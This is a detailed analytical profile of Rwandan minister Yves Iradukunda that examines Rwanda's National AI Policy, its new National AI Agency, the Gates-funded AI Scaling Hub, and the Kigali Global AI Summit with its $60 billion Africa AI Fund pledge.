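# Yves Iradukunda on Rwanda's National AI Policy and African AI Diplomacy

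## Who is Yves Iradukunda, and what is the job?

Yves Iradukunda is Minister of State in Rwanda's Ministry of Information and Communication Technology and Innovation (MINICT), a junior minister who serves alongside the full minister. President Paul Kagame appointed Iradukunda on 18 September 2025. For the five and a half years before that, Iradukunda was the ministry's Permanent Secretary, the senior official who runs its administration under the minister. During that time, Rwanda wrote its National AI Policy, which the Cabinet approved on 20 April 2023, and Kigali hosted the Global AI Summit on Africa in April 2025.

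Rwanda builds no frontier AI models, and a junior minister in Kigali has no power over the companies that do. Statements by Rwandan technology officials still matter because their government set up AI institutions early and argues abroad that Africa should help write the rules. In July 2026, Kagame told the AI for Good Global Summit, a UN-backed meeting in Geneva, that AI must benefit people across the world, including in Africa. allAfrica's report on the speech, *Rwanda* (2026), also pointed readers to news that he would co-chair a new global commission on AI. The Cabinet had approved a National AI Agency a month earlier. In *Rwanda Approves National AI Agency*, Whitehead (2026) called Rwanda the first African country with a dedicated AI institution, but in the story's summary Whitehead claimed only that the agency is the first of its kind in Rwanda.

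Rwanda's resources for AI are more modest than its diplomacy. According to DG Trésor, the French treasury department, the country ranked third in sub-Saharan Africa and 78th in the world for AI readiness in 2024, up six places in a year. Readiness means having the skills, data, infrastructure, institutions and rules to use AI. Rwanda ranked 51st worldwide for government, 108th for technology and 118th for infrastructure and data. Its officials therefore represent a government that is much better prepared for AI than the country's networks and firms.

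This report often mentions four organisations. MINICT, Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation, develops and coordinates national policy on information technology, communication and innovation, according to its *About The Ministry*. C4IR Rwanda, the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution in Kigali, helps the government design and test rules for AI and data. UNDP's *Assessment of Rwanda's Potential in AI and Innovation* (2026) describes it as the first African member of a World Economic Forum network. GIZ, the German Corporation for International Cooperation, is Germany's development agency and worked with MINICT on *The National AI Policy* (2023). Smart Africa is an alliance of African states that coordinates digital policy. People move between these organisations. Paula Ingabire, the Minister of ICT and Innovation, for example, was once Smart Africa coordinator.

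### From career advice to telecommunications

Iradukunda earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics and computer science at Oklahoma Christian University, as a Rwanda Presidential Scholar according to Bridge2Rwanda's *Yves Iradukunda*. Bridge2Rwanda, an organisation that works with young Rwandan scholars, was Iradukunda's first employer. Iradukunda advised students there on careers, placed and mentored them, and co-founded Emerging Leaders and Entrepreneurs of Rwanda, a leadership organisation.

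Iradukunda next worked at MASS Design Group, a design firm with offices in the United States and Kigali, overseeing operations across the international offices and coordinating design and construction projects. Iradukunda then became Rwanda country director of Allan & Gill Gray Philanthropy. The official biography also lists an MBA from the African Leadership University School of Business. Kagame made Iradukunda Permanent Secretary in March 2020.

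Apart from the first degree, little in this history is technical. Iradukunda has made his career as a manager with a long interest in training people, and this history includes no earlier post in telecommunications regulation or AI research. The speaker biography on MWC Kigali's *Yves Iradukunda*, a page for a 2025 mobile-industry conference, matches the ministry's text word for word, so the two count as a single official account.

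Biographies covering Iradukunda's years as Permanent Secretary focus more on telecommunications than on AI. eLearning Africa's *Yves Iradukunda*, a speaker biography from an education-technology conference, credits Iradukunda with being "instrumental in shaping the telecommunications policy of Rwanda" and with brokering partnerships to extend connectivity. Speaker biographies tend to flatter, and this one identifies no particular decision. It does list a more specific role as a Board Deputy of the EDISON Alliance, a network that aimed to connect one billion people to essential services by 2025. At eLearning Africa's 2024 conference, Iradukunda's sessions included one on robotics and coding in school curricula.

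This work is relevant to AI because most AI services reach people over a network, and Rwanda's readiness score is weakest on infrastructure and data. Five years of work on coverage and digital skills would have given Iradukunda reason to treat AI as a problem of access as well as of rules. That experience plausibly informs his later arguments about inclusion, but this is an inference from his career.

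### What the two posts can decide

The clearest official description of the Permanent Secretary's job dates from November 2017. *Prime Minister's Order No 113/03 of 08/11/2017* (2017), published in Rwanda's Official Gazette, set out the structure of MINICT's predecessor, the Ministry of Information Technology and Communication. The ministry's functions included developing policies and strategies, drawing up rules for the sector, finding money for it and supervising the public bodies beneath the ministry. The minister's office was small, with an adviser, an internal auditor and an assistant. The legal adviser, procurement officer, human resources specialist and public relations officer belonged to the Permanent Secretary's office.

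The Permanent Secretary probably also managed the ministry's money. The public finance law in force when Iradukunda arrived (Rwanda's Official Gazette, 2013) made the administrative head of a public body its chief budget manager, and in a ministry that description fits the Permanent Secretary. The chief budget manager answered for the careful use of the body's funds, and the Chamber of Deputies could demand an explanation of how the body had spent them. A new law replaced this one in 2022.

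A Permanent Secretary therefore has a great deal of influence over whether a policy gets drafted, staffed and paid for, but the Cabinet decides whether to adopt it. The Cabinet consists of the Prime Minister, Ministers, Ministers of State and any other members the President chooses, as allAfrica explained in August 2024, and Permanent Secretaries are not on that list. The 2017 order classes the post as a political appointment, unlike the neutral career post of the same name in Britain. When the Cabinet approved the National AI Policy, Iradukunda headed the administration of the ministry that had written it, and so was a participant in the work but not necessarily the policy's author.

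With his 2025 promotion, Iradukunda gave up administrative control and gained political standing. Under Rwanda's constitution (Official Gazette, 2023), Ministers of State can issue orders to implement laws on matters within their responsibilities. The Cabinet normally debates drafts of these orders. Ministers of State share the Cabinet's collective responsibility, cannot hold another paid job, and lose office if the Prime Minister resigns. The Chamber of Deputies can question them, and it can remove one of them by a two-thirds vote in a secret ballot if a fifth of its members have signed the motion.

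How much of this power Iradukunda holds over AI depends on the Prime Minister, who under the constitution decides what each Minister of State is responsible for. Some Ministers of State have an explicit field. The finance ministry's 2024 organisation chart (MINECOFIN, 2024) has a Minister of State in charge of the National Treasury, with an office of seven that includes a risk analyst and a specialist in financial operations. Iradukunda's title carries no such field, so it doesn't show whether he or the full minister is responsible for AI. There is also no predecessor to judge by, since *Yves Iradukunda Named Rwanda's Minister of State for ICT and Innovation* (Onyeagoro, 2025) described the position as newly created, and the 2017 chart does not include it.

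### Iradukunda, Ingabire and Rurangwa

In practice Ingabire leads on AI in public. When the Cabinet approved the National AI Agency in June 2026, KT Press' *Rwanda's AI ambition takes shape as cabinet approves new agency* (2026) used her remarks on AI talent and the national policy to explain the government's aims. On 15 October 2025, four weeks after the promotion, she led a ministry delegation that toured AI and sensor laboratories at the University of Rwanda, with Iradukunda as a member. The account by TAIRI Lab, one of the laboratories on the tour, describes the ministers meeting student researchers but does not quote Iradukunda.

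The administrative work passed to Eraste Rurangwa, who became Permanent Secretary in the same round of appointments. Rurangwa is a former software developer who had spent more than four years at the National Cyber Security Authority. The ministry says Rurangwa headed the authority's Data Protection Office, while allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2025), reprinting the Kigali daily The New Times, describes Rurangwa as the office's acting head. In either case, Rurangwa has experience in privacy regulation, which may come to matter as much for AI as anything in the two ministers' portfolios.

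Authority over AI has since spread beyond these three people. On 27 October 2026 Kagame appointed three senior officers to the National AI Agency: Olivier Twagirayezu for operations, Jessica Ingabire (a different person from the minister) for delivery and Robert Kayinamura for strategy and partnerships. Twagirayezu had spent five years at Smart Africa before running the Rwanda AI Scaling Hub, one of the ministry's programmes. According to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), the agency's mandate covers AI ethics and safety, research, skills, government transformation and international partnerships. A reader might otherwise assume that much of this work is Iradukunda's.

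### A succession that did not happen

Njoya (2025), in *Rwanda Names Tech Policy Veteran Yves Iradukunda as New Minister of ICT*, wrongly stated that Iradukunda was succeeding Ingabire, who had "previously served as the full minister". The New Times reported on the day of the announcement that Iradukunda was the ministry's first Minister of State, and that Rurangwa was filling Iradukunda's old post.

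Ingabire remained Minister of ICT and Innovation. The ministry listed all three officials in their present posts in June 2026. When Kagame replaced the ministers of infrastructure, public service and trade that month, allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) listed no appointments at MINICT. It did list two Ministers of State for infrastructure, who joined a new full minister there, so MINICT's similar arrangement is ordinary. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported that Ingabire was still speaking as minister at a youth event with Kagame on 21 October 2026. RNA News' *Uwacu Julienne a été nommée Ministre de la Fonction Publique* (2026) shows no change at the ministry in the following week's appointments, although its list describes the AI agency as a national institute of creative arts.

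Njoya's error also weakens the rest of that article. Njoya describes Iradukunda's mandate as running from startups and rural access to cybersecurity and digital sovereignty. That would fit a full minister's portfolio, but it is poor evidence of what a Minister of State is responsible for.

Out-of-date titles are a smaller problem. eLearning Africa still calls Iradukunda Permanent Secretary on a page advertising its May 2027 conference, and Bridge2Rwanda still uses that title too. The date of an event is a better guide to his role when he spoke than the title beside his name, because he was an administrator before 18 September 2025 and a member of the Cabinet afterwards.

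### How much of a personal view is on record

Few of Iradukunda's own statements on AI are public. They consist of a ministry podcast, some notes in newsletters, and speeches, including one in Kuwait, that journalists or event organisers reported. These sources give little evidence of how he thinks about AI, and each kind has its own weakness.

Someone else selects reported speech, and sometimes translates it, before it reaches the reader. For example, Onyeagoro quotes Iradukunda's statement on becoming Minister of State as a commitment to "shaping a brighter future for Rwandans through transformative technology", while Njoya's version has "better" instead of "brighter" and "technologies" instead of "technology". The difference doesn't matter here, but changing one or two words in a sentence about who should control African data could alter the position. In the statement, Iradukunda thanks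 Kagame and promises effort, but does not mention AI.

A podcast preserves more of the speaker's own words, so it is the best of the three for tone and reasoning. But it is still the ministry's channel, and a guest from the ministry's leadership is unlikely to face a hostile question. Newsletter notes are weaker sources because staff may well write the short texts that appear under a senior official's name. Under the 2017 structure, the public relations officer worked in the Permanent Secretary's office.

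Collective responsibility now binds Iradukunda to Cabinet decisions, and Iradukunda would not have lasted five years as Permanent Secretary while contradicting the minister in public. Anyone in either post would express agreement with government policy, so that agreement reveals little about private conviction. Emphasis is more informative. If Iradukunda returns to the same concern before different audiences, or gives a point more emphasis than the policy, Ingabire or Kagame does, that is reasonable evidence of a personal priority. Silence on a topic is weak evidence because so few of the speeches survive in full.

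## How was Rwanda's National AI Policy made, and what has it produced?

Iradukunda, then Permanent Secretary, has given no known first-hand account of how MINICT and its partners wrote the National AI Policy. The official texts credit institutions, and Ingabire spoke for the government when it launched the policy in 2023. There is therefore no way to distinguish Iradukunda's contribution from the ministry's.

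### From diagnosis to Cabinet approval

The policy's recommendations are based on a diagnostic assessment of what was helping and hindering the use of AI in Rwanda, according to the policy summary from the Ministry of ICT and Innovation. The summary does not include the assessment itself, but it describes the problems the government wanted to fix: startups had trouble getting computing power, most public and private data was inaccessible, too little of it was digital, and few ministries used AI.

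The drafters also consulted more than 120 people through eight workshops, eight surveys and a round of interviews. These consultations produced a list of five sectors where AI might bring the most benefit: healthcare, banking and digital payments, e-commerce and trade, transport, and agriculture.

MINICT developed the policy with the Rwanda Utilities Regulatory Authority (RURA), which also wrote the country's guidelines on AI ethics. GIZ supported the work through FAIR Forward, its AI programme, alongside C4IR Rwanda and The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance. The French Embassy in Rwanda says German development cooperation helped write the text. The World Economic Forum says C4IR's role was to adapt international experience to Rwandan conditions. Neither account identifies who wrote which parts, so it is hard to judge how much of the policy came from the Rwandan government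 rather than its advisers.

The Cabinet approved the policy on 20 April 2023, according to *Rwandan government approves National AI Policy*, a briefing by the consultancy Access Partnership. At the launch later that year, Ingabire said Rwanda was positioning itself as Africa's leading place to develop and test trustworthy AI, allAfrica reported.

### What the policy contains

*Artificial Intelligence Background*, a page by Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation, states the vision as "to become a global center for AI research and innovation". The mission is to use AI for economic growth and a better quality of life, and to make Rwanda a global innovator in responsible and inclusive AI.

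The policy sets five national objectives. The government wants Rwanda to be "Africa's AI Lab and Responsible AI Champion", to build skills and AI literacy, and to create an open, secure and trusted data ecosystem. The other two are to transform the public sector so that it adopts AI, and to speed up responsible adoption by private firms.

The policy groups its 14 recommendations into six priority areas. Three are "enablers", two are "accelerators" and one is a "safeguard".

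| Priority area | Type | Main recommendations | One measure of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills and AI literacy | Enabler | A national skills programme with apprenticeships; public and private money for master's degrees and PhDs; AI in school curricula | Professionals trained |
| Infrastructure and computing | Enabler | Affordable cloud computing for firms and researchers; a data centre in Rwanda to serve the continent | Change in the cost of cloud services |
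| Data | Enabler | A taskforce on data sharing; help for public bodies to digitise their data | Size of open datasets ready for AI |
| Public sector | Accelerator | Pilot projects; procurement rules for AI; a fund to share the risk of research | AI systems in government use |
| Private sector | Accelerator | Five national AI projects; co-investment in startups; a Presidential Council on AI | Venture capital for AI |
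| Ethics | Safeguard | Promotion of RURA's guidelines; AI ethics officers in government; membership of international forums | Firms and public bodies using the guidelines |

An implementation plan turns these recommendations into more than 70 activities over five financial years, starting in 2023/24. More than a dozen institutions each lead at least one. The full plan has a budget for each area, but the published summary omits the figures, so outsiders cannot compare spending with promises.

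Ingabire put the share devoted to skills at 70 per cent when she launched the policy, according to a June 2026 column by Carl Mabuka that allAfrica republished. In Paris in February 2025 she told The New Times that talent made up "maybe 60 per cent". In the summary, skills account for four of the 14 recommendations and 21 of the activities, less than a third of each. Some training appears under other headings, and the percentages may refer to money, so Ingabire's figures are safer to read as a statement of priority than as a measurement.

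### C4IR Rwanda's place in the plan

C4IR Rwanda helped design the policy and then received a large share of the work. MINICT, C4IR or both lead every activity in the data area, including the public-private taskforce that is supposed to write rules and protocols for data sharing. C4IR also helps choose the five national AI projects and build prototypes of them.

Its other main task is an annual AI readiness index for Rwanda. Unlike with the international rankings, Rwandans would choose what to measure and could use the results to direct spending. MINICT's undated web page lists the index among C4IR's ongoing projects but describes a tool that the partners are still designing, so the yearly index had apparently not begun when the ministry wrote the page.

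C4IR is a collaboration between the World Economic Forum and MINICT, which hosts it, according to the Forum's *C4IR Rwanda*. The partners signed the agreement in January 2020 and launched the centre on 31 March 2022, about a year before the Cabinet approved the policy. Crystal Rugege is its managing director. *Lead, Data Governance & AI Safety*, a C4IR Rwanda job notice, describes the centre as a platform for public-private collaboration. Companies, officials and researchers can work on a draft rule there and test it before a ministry or regulator adopts it.

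Neither the Forum's profile nor the job notice identifies who pays C4IR's core costs. The Gates Foundation funds the AI Scaling Hub, a programme inside the centre, but that funding is separate from the centre's own budget. Accountability is a little clearer, because MINICT hosts the centre and Parliament can question the ministry's political leaders about its work. A private partner in the same arrangement does not have to answer to Rwandan voters.

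The job notice also gives a rare view of how Rwanda intends to manage AI safety in practice. The person appointed would assess the risks of every AI system in the Hub, audit each one throughout its life, and check whether datasets are representative. But they would report to the Hub's director, who is also responsible for getting the same systems into use. An internal reviewer can catch many faults, but only an outside body could stop a project that the director wanted to continue.

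### From a Responsible AI Office to a National AI Agency

Because so many institutions were leading parts of the plan, MINICT planned in 2023 for a Responsible AI Office inside the ministry to coordinate them. The government was to set up the office during the policy's first year. The office would drive the implementation plan, monitor and evaluate progress, promote responsible AI in government and business, and represent Rwanda in international discussions. It would also run some activities itself, such as a scheme of tax relief and grants for employers who retrain staff.

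It is unclear how fully this office was ever established. iAfrica reported that the new National AI Agency takes over responsibilities from an "AI Office" within MINICT, so some such unit probably existed. But Ingabire's comments in 2026 suggest that it had little authority. She said in The New Times' *Inside the newly approved National AI Agency* that several institutions were doing important AI work, "yet none holding a single mandate" to carry it out nationally. The Responsible AI Office was meant to coordinate the national effort, so either the government never gave it the planned mandate or the mandate proved too weak to be effective.

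The Cabinet approved the agency on 8 June 2026, just over three years after it approved the policy. Ingabire told the newspaper that "readiness is not the same as delivery" and listed five problems for the agency to solve: slow implementation, poor access to data, too little computing infrastructure, difficulty attracting talent, and a shortage of investment. The 2023 policy had covered the first four in some form, along with finance for startups, so her list is a fairly frank account of what the policy had not yet fixed.

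She also said that C4IR will keep to policy design, testing rules and bringing organisations together, while the agency will build infrastructure, develop talent and put AI systems into use at scale. In practice the two roles overlap, because C4IR hosts the Scaling Hub, which exists to put AI systems into use at scale.

On 27 October 2026, Kagame appointed three people to the agency. Olivier Twagirayezu, the operations chief, had already run an AI programme at the Hub. Jessica Ingabire, the delivery chief, has a master's degree in technology and policy from MIT and worked as an analyst in the President's office from 2018 to 2020, according to allAfrica. None of the three is the agency's chief executive, and the account of their appointments does not include the agency's budget, staff numbers or opening date.

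The small coordinating office that had been recommended, due within a year, became a larger national agency that was still recruiting its leaders three and a half years later. The planned office had "responsible" in its name and was meant to champion responsible AI, but the Cabinet gave the agency the broader task of accelerating development, innovation, adoption, investment and governance, allAfrica reported in June. The agency's mandate still includes ethics and safety, along with several commercial aims.

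### The AI Scaling Hub

The Rwanda AI Scaling Hub is the most concrete programme to follow the policy, and Iradukunda has spoken about it. At the Kigali summit in April 2025, the government agreed to set up the hub with the Gates Foundation, as Sugira (2025) reported in *Rwanda signs $7.5m deal with Gates Foundation to launch AI hub*. It was the first of four such hubs the foundation planned in Africa.

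On 16 October 2025, four weeks after becoming Minister of State, Iradukunda told senators that funding had grown from $7.5 million over three years to $17.5 million, or about 25 billion Rwandan francs. Iradukunda expected the budget to keep growing and the first applications to be in operation in 2026, and said that some of the money would go to local startups. The New Times' *Key projects as Rwanda's AI hub funding rises to Rwf25bn* (2025) described five projects:

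- a telemedicine service that assesses symptoms and gives advice in Kinyarwanda, including by voice and text message;
- a system to forecast demand for medicines and compare suppliers' prices;
- ultrasound tools that let nurses and midwives with little training estimate the stage of a pregnancy and spot high-risk cases;
- farming advice for smallholders by WhatsApp, text message and phone;
- software that marks photographed answer sheets in English and mathematics for the first five grades of primary school.

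Iradukunda said of the last of these that AI could "help bridge the teacher-student gap" in overcrowded classrooms. This is a practical argument about a shortage of teachers' time, but a single remark at an event about the programme is weak evidence of Iradukunda's wider views.

The projects suit the country's circumstances because several work over basic phones and all apply AI to existing services. Their weak points are funding and the time they are taking. One foreign foundation supplied the initial grant, and Iradukunda's forecast of a growing budget was not a donor commitment. In June 2026, allAfrica's report on the new agency still described the government and its partners as supporting the development of these applications, and gave no example of one in routine national use. The government had announced a larger plan in March 2025 for 50 AI applications across health, education, agriculture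 and public administration, according to the International Science Council (2026). It is unclear whether the Hub's five count towards the 50.

### Readiness scores

Officials and journalists usually measure Rwanda's progress with the Government AI Readiness Index from Oxford Insights, a British consultancy. The government has a direct interest in the result because the National AI Policy made the country's position in a well-known index one of its measures of success.

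Rwanda rose from tenth in sub-Saharan Africa in 2021 to third in 2024, when it ranked 78th in the world. The newest edition, for 2025, ranks it 74th of 195 countries and fifth in sub-Saharan Africa, behind South Africa, Mauritius, Kenya and Nigeria (Iida, Rahim and colleagues, 2026). That edition was published in January 2026 to replace a December 2025 version that contained incorrect scores.

Oxford Insights changed its method between the editions, so the difference in ranks does not show that Rwanda rose four places in the world or fell two in the region. Earlier indexes measured whether governments were ready to use AI in public services, while the 2025 index measures how far a government can harness AI to benefit the public, with 69 indicators in six groups. The scores within the 2025 edition are more useful than the change in rank.

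| Group of indicators, 2025 | Rwanda's score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Governance | 78.75 |
| Policy capacity | 73.00 |
| Resilience | 55.62 |
| Public sector adoption | 53.62 |
| AI infrastructure | 33.92 |
| Development and diffusion | 29.36 |

Rwanda's governance score is the highest in sub-Saharan Africa and slightly above Singapore's 78.30. Its infrastructure score is well below Kenya's 39.17 and South Africa's 60.05. Its lowest score is for development and diffusion, which covers the strength of the AI industry and the supply of skilled people, the area the policy was meant to prioritize.

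A country can get a high governance score without an AI law, because the index also gives credit for principles and non-binding programmes. Iida and colleagues found that Namibia was the only country in the region with published AI ethics guidelines, although MINICT's policy describes RURA's guidelines as published. Either the researchers missed them or RURA, whose tasks under the policy included promoting them, had not made them easy to find.

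### Was Rwanda first?

Techsoma, a technology news site, accurately called Rwanda's document "one of Africa's first national AI policies". Mauritius had published a national AI strategy in 2018, and Egypt did so in 2021. Access Partnership called Rwanda the first African country to design such a policy, and iAfrica called it the first to adopt a comprehensive one. Rwanda's could be first only under a definition of "policy" that excludes the earlier strategies, and neither Access Partnership nor iAfrica offers one.

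Mabuka and Whitehead's claim that the agency was the continent's first dedicated AI institution is even weaker, because Ethiopia already had the Ethiopian Artificial Intelligence Institute. Iida and colleagues describe that institute as exploring uses of AI in agriculture, healthcare and justice. Ethiopia had also set aside 1.13 billion birr, about $7.7 million, for investment in AI. Rwanda's agency may have a wider mandate, and can reasonably be called the country's first standalone AI institution.

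### Specialists, computing power and a missing law

Mabuka, who helps run a small software company, once needed someone to adapt a language model to Kinyarwanda. Mabuka could think of two people in Kigali who could do it, and both were busy for the year. The column also describes losing talent to foreign employers, since a good engineer can earn as much in a month working remotely for a Berlin company as a local contract pays in a quarter. This evidence is anecdotal, and Mabuka admits to having a business interest in a larger pool of engineers. But UNDP's *Assessing Rwanda's Potential in Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Innovation* (2026) also found few advanced specialists relative to demand, as well as limited knowledge of AI among policymakers and regulators.

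One of the policy's measures of success is "skills export", the number of AI professionals trained in Rwanda who go on to work elsewhere, whether abroad or remotely from home. The implementation plan would therefore count the engineer with a Berlin salary, whom Mabuka considers a loss, as progress. Both can be true if enough engineers stay, but the plan's summary gives no number for how many are enough.

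The government is responding to the shortage mainly with more training. In July 2026 the Cabinet approved the Rwanda Institute of Computing, a new part of the University of Rwanda that will teach advanced degrees in AI and cybersecurity. It was planned to open in September 2026, according to KT Press' *University of Rwanda Launches AI Degree Program* (2026). Members of Parliament had a full day of AI training in November 2025, according to Cenfri's *Members of Rwandan Parliament receive training on AI*. The degrees will take years to relieve the shortage and don't address the pay gap with Berlin.

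In August 2026 Samuel Mizero, founder of the coding startup UMVA AI, asked the new agency to press for cheaper electricity. Jean Marc Ntirushwa, whose company built a tool that digitises handwritten Kinyarwanda, wanted domestic data centres and said institutions often refuse access to paper records because the records are confidential. Esther Kunda, MINICT's director general for innovation and emerging technologies, told The New Times that the agency would arrange shared computing and data-centre capacity so that no company has to bear the full cost alone. She also promised the agency would not compete with startups by building everything itself. She did not address electricity prices or the confidential records in the answers that allAfrica republished.

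Shared computing would help, since UNDP found that Rwandan innovators often rely on expensive foreign cloud services. MINICT had already recommended affordable computing in 2023, along with a study of a continental data centre. In April 2026 UNDP was still advising the government to put the policy's implementation plan into operation and to create an investment fund for AI, although the plan already included a co-investment fund. UNDP is broadly favourable to the government's programme, so its advice is better evidence of slow delivery than the complaints of individual founders.

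A New Times editorial carried by allAfrica, *Rwanda's AI Agency Is Timely, but Delivery Will Matter Most* (2026), made a similar point. It supported the agency but warned against adding a layer of bureaucracy that duplicates existing work. Ingabire responds that the agency will build on existing programmes and that C4IR will stay. Keeping C4IR avoids the disruption of a merger but leaves one more institution to coordinate.

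Rwanda has no binding law specific to AI. In allAfrica's *Rwanda's Skills-First Path to Ai Governance* (2026), Moses Mugisha, president of the Rwanda Law Student Forum, accepts the government's reason for putting skills first, which is that regulators cannot enforce rules on systems they do not understand. But dealers already import cars with self-driving hardware, and companies are collecting data in Rwanda for humanoid robots. Mugisha argues that if one of these machines injured someone, it would be legally unclear who was responsible.

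Mugisha wants an AI Act with a rule modelled on Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act, requiring both developers and the organisations that use their systems to assess risks continuously. Article 9 covers less than Mugisha suggests, because it applies to providers, while other parts of the European Act set lighter duties for users of high-risk systems. The criticism of the agency is stronger, because the government has not explained whether the agency could order a company to withdraw a dangerous system, even though its mandate includes safety and KT Press expects it to coordinate regulation.

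## What did Rwanda seek and gain by hosting the Global AI Summit on Africa?

Rwanda's 2023 policy recommended joining international forums on AI. On 3 and 4 April 2025, C4IR Rwanda and MINICT held the first Global AI Summit on Africa at the Kigali Convention Centre, in collaboration with the World Economic Forum. Its theme, "AI and Africa's Demographic Dividend", refers to the continent's young workforce. More than 60 per cent of Africans are under 25, according to the Mastercard Foundation's *Global AI Summit on Africa*. The foundation, which supported a youth panel at the summit, expects that by 2035 more young people will enter the workforce each year in Africa than in the rest of the world combined.

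Attendance figures differ. C4IR Rwanda's *Global AI Summit on Africa 2025* (2025) gives more than 2,000 delegates and at least 97 nationalities. The New Times and Ochieng's *Key takeaways from the Global AI Summit on Africa* (2025), written for UNDP, both reported over 1,000 participants. The organisers also counted more than 1,000 international delegates, so the lower figure may refer only to them.

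On the first day, Kagame shared a panel with President Faure Gnassingbé of Togo, Kenya's prime cabinet secretary, the heads of the African Union Commission and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), and the Zimbabwean telecoms entrepreneur Strive Masiyiwa. The programme also listed remarks by Bill Gates and by Sam Altman of OpenAI.

### What the organisers wanted

Before the summit, the organisers sent potential sponsors a brochure, C4IR Rwanda's *Partnership Proposal*. It set out aims for the continent, including a shared vision for AI, fairer access to the technology and a list of projects worth expanding. It also advertised the host as "Africa's innovation hub". Sponsorship packages ranged from $40,000 to more than $600,000, and the more expensive ones included speaking roles.

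Rwanda also promoted the summit in Washington. On 6 April, Yorktown Solutions, a firm working for the Rwanda Development Board, filed the summit's web page with the US Department of Justice as material it was distributing on the board's behalf. Rwanda therefore wanted to attract investors and build a reputation, as well as secure an African agreement on AI.

According to allAfrica, Ingabire said in a panel on the first day that she hoped the summit would create an AI fund, through which African countries and their partners would commit to raising money for computing, talent and energy.

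### Iradukunda's part

Iradukunda was still Permanent Secretary and ran the administration of one of the two host organisations, so he probably had some part in the preparations, though there is no public account of his role. The organisers' programme for 3 April lists Ingabire as a speaker and MINICT's Esther Kunda as a moderator, but does not list Iradukunda.

The firmest evidence that Iradukunda was at the summit is *AI, Africa & Ambition*, the first episode of Tech Decoded, a podcast that MINICT makes with GIZ. Iradukunda recorded it with the host, Murungi Sarah, on the sidelines of the summit. According to the episode's published description, the conversation covers policy, infrastructure, global partnerships and local talent, and how Rwanda is embracing AI as "a catalyst for inclusive, sustainable growth". The producers wrote that description to attract listeners, and it gives the topics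 but not what Iradukunda argued about them.

Iradukunda later signed a short note about the summit in *TechHubChronicles* (2025), MINICT's newsletter for April to August. According to the note, "country leaders committed USD 60 billion" in Kigali to a sovereign and inclusive AI ecosystem, a milestone that reflected a shared ambition to keep Africa from being left behind. The note is the only known statement about the summit's results under his name, and it describes the money more confidently than the summit's declaration does.

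### Kagame's case for common African rules

President Kagame made the most prominent argument for harmonised regulation. He asked the summit to invest in reliable power and other digital infrastructure, a trained workforce, and faster continental integration, which he said would help to harmonise AI rules and raise funds. His reasoning was mainly commercial. Entrepreneurs had told him that it was hard to expand, and he said that Africa's "regulatory fragmentation" was a big reason. For example, a firm whose diagnostic software is approved in Kigali may have to seek approval again in Nairobi.

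Kagame also acknowledged uncertainty about privacy and safety, and warned of "terrible things" if people involved AI too much in politics. He proposed no specific rule or enforcement body. Ochieng quotes him as saying that Africa must be "an active player" in AI and not just a market. The quote does not appear in the published speech, so Kagame may have said it during the panel.

Other speakers had different ideas of what common rules would involve. Lerato Mataboge, the African Union's commissioner for infrastructure and energy, wanted Africans to help write the global rules and to receive a fairer share of AI resources, The New Times reported. Lacina Koné, who heads Smart Africa, asked for compatibility more than uniformity. Amutorine's *Reflections from Kigali* quotes him as describing "every size fitting together". Ingabire pointed to Rwanda's regulatory sandboxes, controlled trials in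 which officials observe a new product before settling the rules for it. Sandboxes suit a government that is still learning, but they could add to the fragmentation Kagame complained of if countries draw different conclusions from their trials.

### What the declaration commits its signatories to

The summit ended with the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, which aims to use AI to make African economies more competitive, make the continent a leader in ethical and inclusive AI adoption, and encourage responsible AI development and governance. The *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (AI Expo Africa, 2025) divides the main commitments into six areas.

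| Area | Main commitments |
|---|---|
| Talent | AI education at every level; stronger PhD programmes; an African AI Scientific Panel to study risks and effects |
| Data | A framework for open African datasets and AI models; common formats and encryption standards |
| Computing | Sovereign computing capacity serving every region; affordable access for universities and startups |
| Market | Regional hubs for young companies; an "Africa-first" approach to buying AI |
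| Investment | A $60 billion Africa AI Fund |
| Governance | National policies in line with the African Union's strategy; shared regulatory guidance; frameworks for moving data across borders |

A seventh section endorses the Africa AI Council. The principles also call for safeguards against harm and for protecting privacy and human dignity, but none of the commitments would require anyone to test a powerful model before releasing it.

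The declaration is a political promise, not a treaty. It is worded as an obligation, with "we shall" in most clauses, and ministers and authorised officials signed it. But it has no ratification procedure, deadlines or penalties, and it gives no institution the power to make governments comply.

Even the number of signatories is uncertain. MINICT's newsletter counts 49 African countries, while AI Expo Africa's copy lists 52, plus the African Union and Smart Africa. News Ghana's *Africa’s US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality* (2026) also gives 52 but includes the Democratic Republic of Congo, which, like Tanzania, is missing from AI Expo Africa's list.

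### The $60 billion fund

Under the declaration, the Africa AI Fund "will be established" with public, private and philanthropic capital, and will invest in infrastructure, companies, training and research. The declaration does not assign a share to any government or donor. At the summit, C4IR Rwanda's Crystal Rugege described the fund as an ambition to raise $60 billion, according to The New Times' *What the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence means*. Her description fits the declaration better than Iradukunda's "committed" or the newsletter's "$60 billion pledge".

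Some press coverage also inflated the fund's purpose. allAfrica reported that the fund was meant to lift 11 million people out of poverty and create 500,000 jobs a year by 2030. The organisers' programme used those figures to describe what AI as a whole might do for Africa, so they are a poor measure of the fund's success.

Nine months after the summit, News Ghana found that the fund existed "largely on paper", with no formula for contributions and no public timetable. It cited African Development Bank figures that help explain why. African public debt averaged 66 per cent of GDP in 2024, and more than 20 countries were in debt distress or at high risk of it. A Moroccan official was more hopeful, arguing that having a costed figure suggested serious intent.

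Donald Kaberuka, a Rwandan and former head of the African Development Bank, argued at the summit that the world has enough capital for African AI. Gomera (2025) writes in *The Promise and Challenge of AI for Africa* that the difficulty is directing it, for example from pension funds in ageing rich countries to African firms. Gomera also stressed what else the money could buy, noting that one mid-sized data centre uses as much electricity as 50,000 homes. Koné expected both public and private finance. In June 2025 he suggested that mobile operators would contribute because they already own data centres in Africa and need to get into AI to survive.

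There is no public record of any payment into the Africa AI Fund by early December 2026. The African Development Bank and UNDP launched a separate drive in February 2026 to raise up to $10 billion by 2035, according to eTrade for all's *African Development Bank, UNDP and partners launch the AI 10 Billion Initiative* (2026). The East African Community also adopted a declaration in Kigali for a regional AI fund, iAfrica reported. Money raised for either effort would not show that the 2025 promise had been kept, and both may compete with the Africa AI Fund for the same donors.

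### The Africa AI Council

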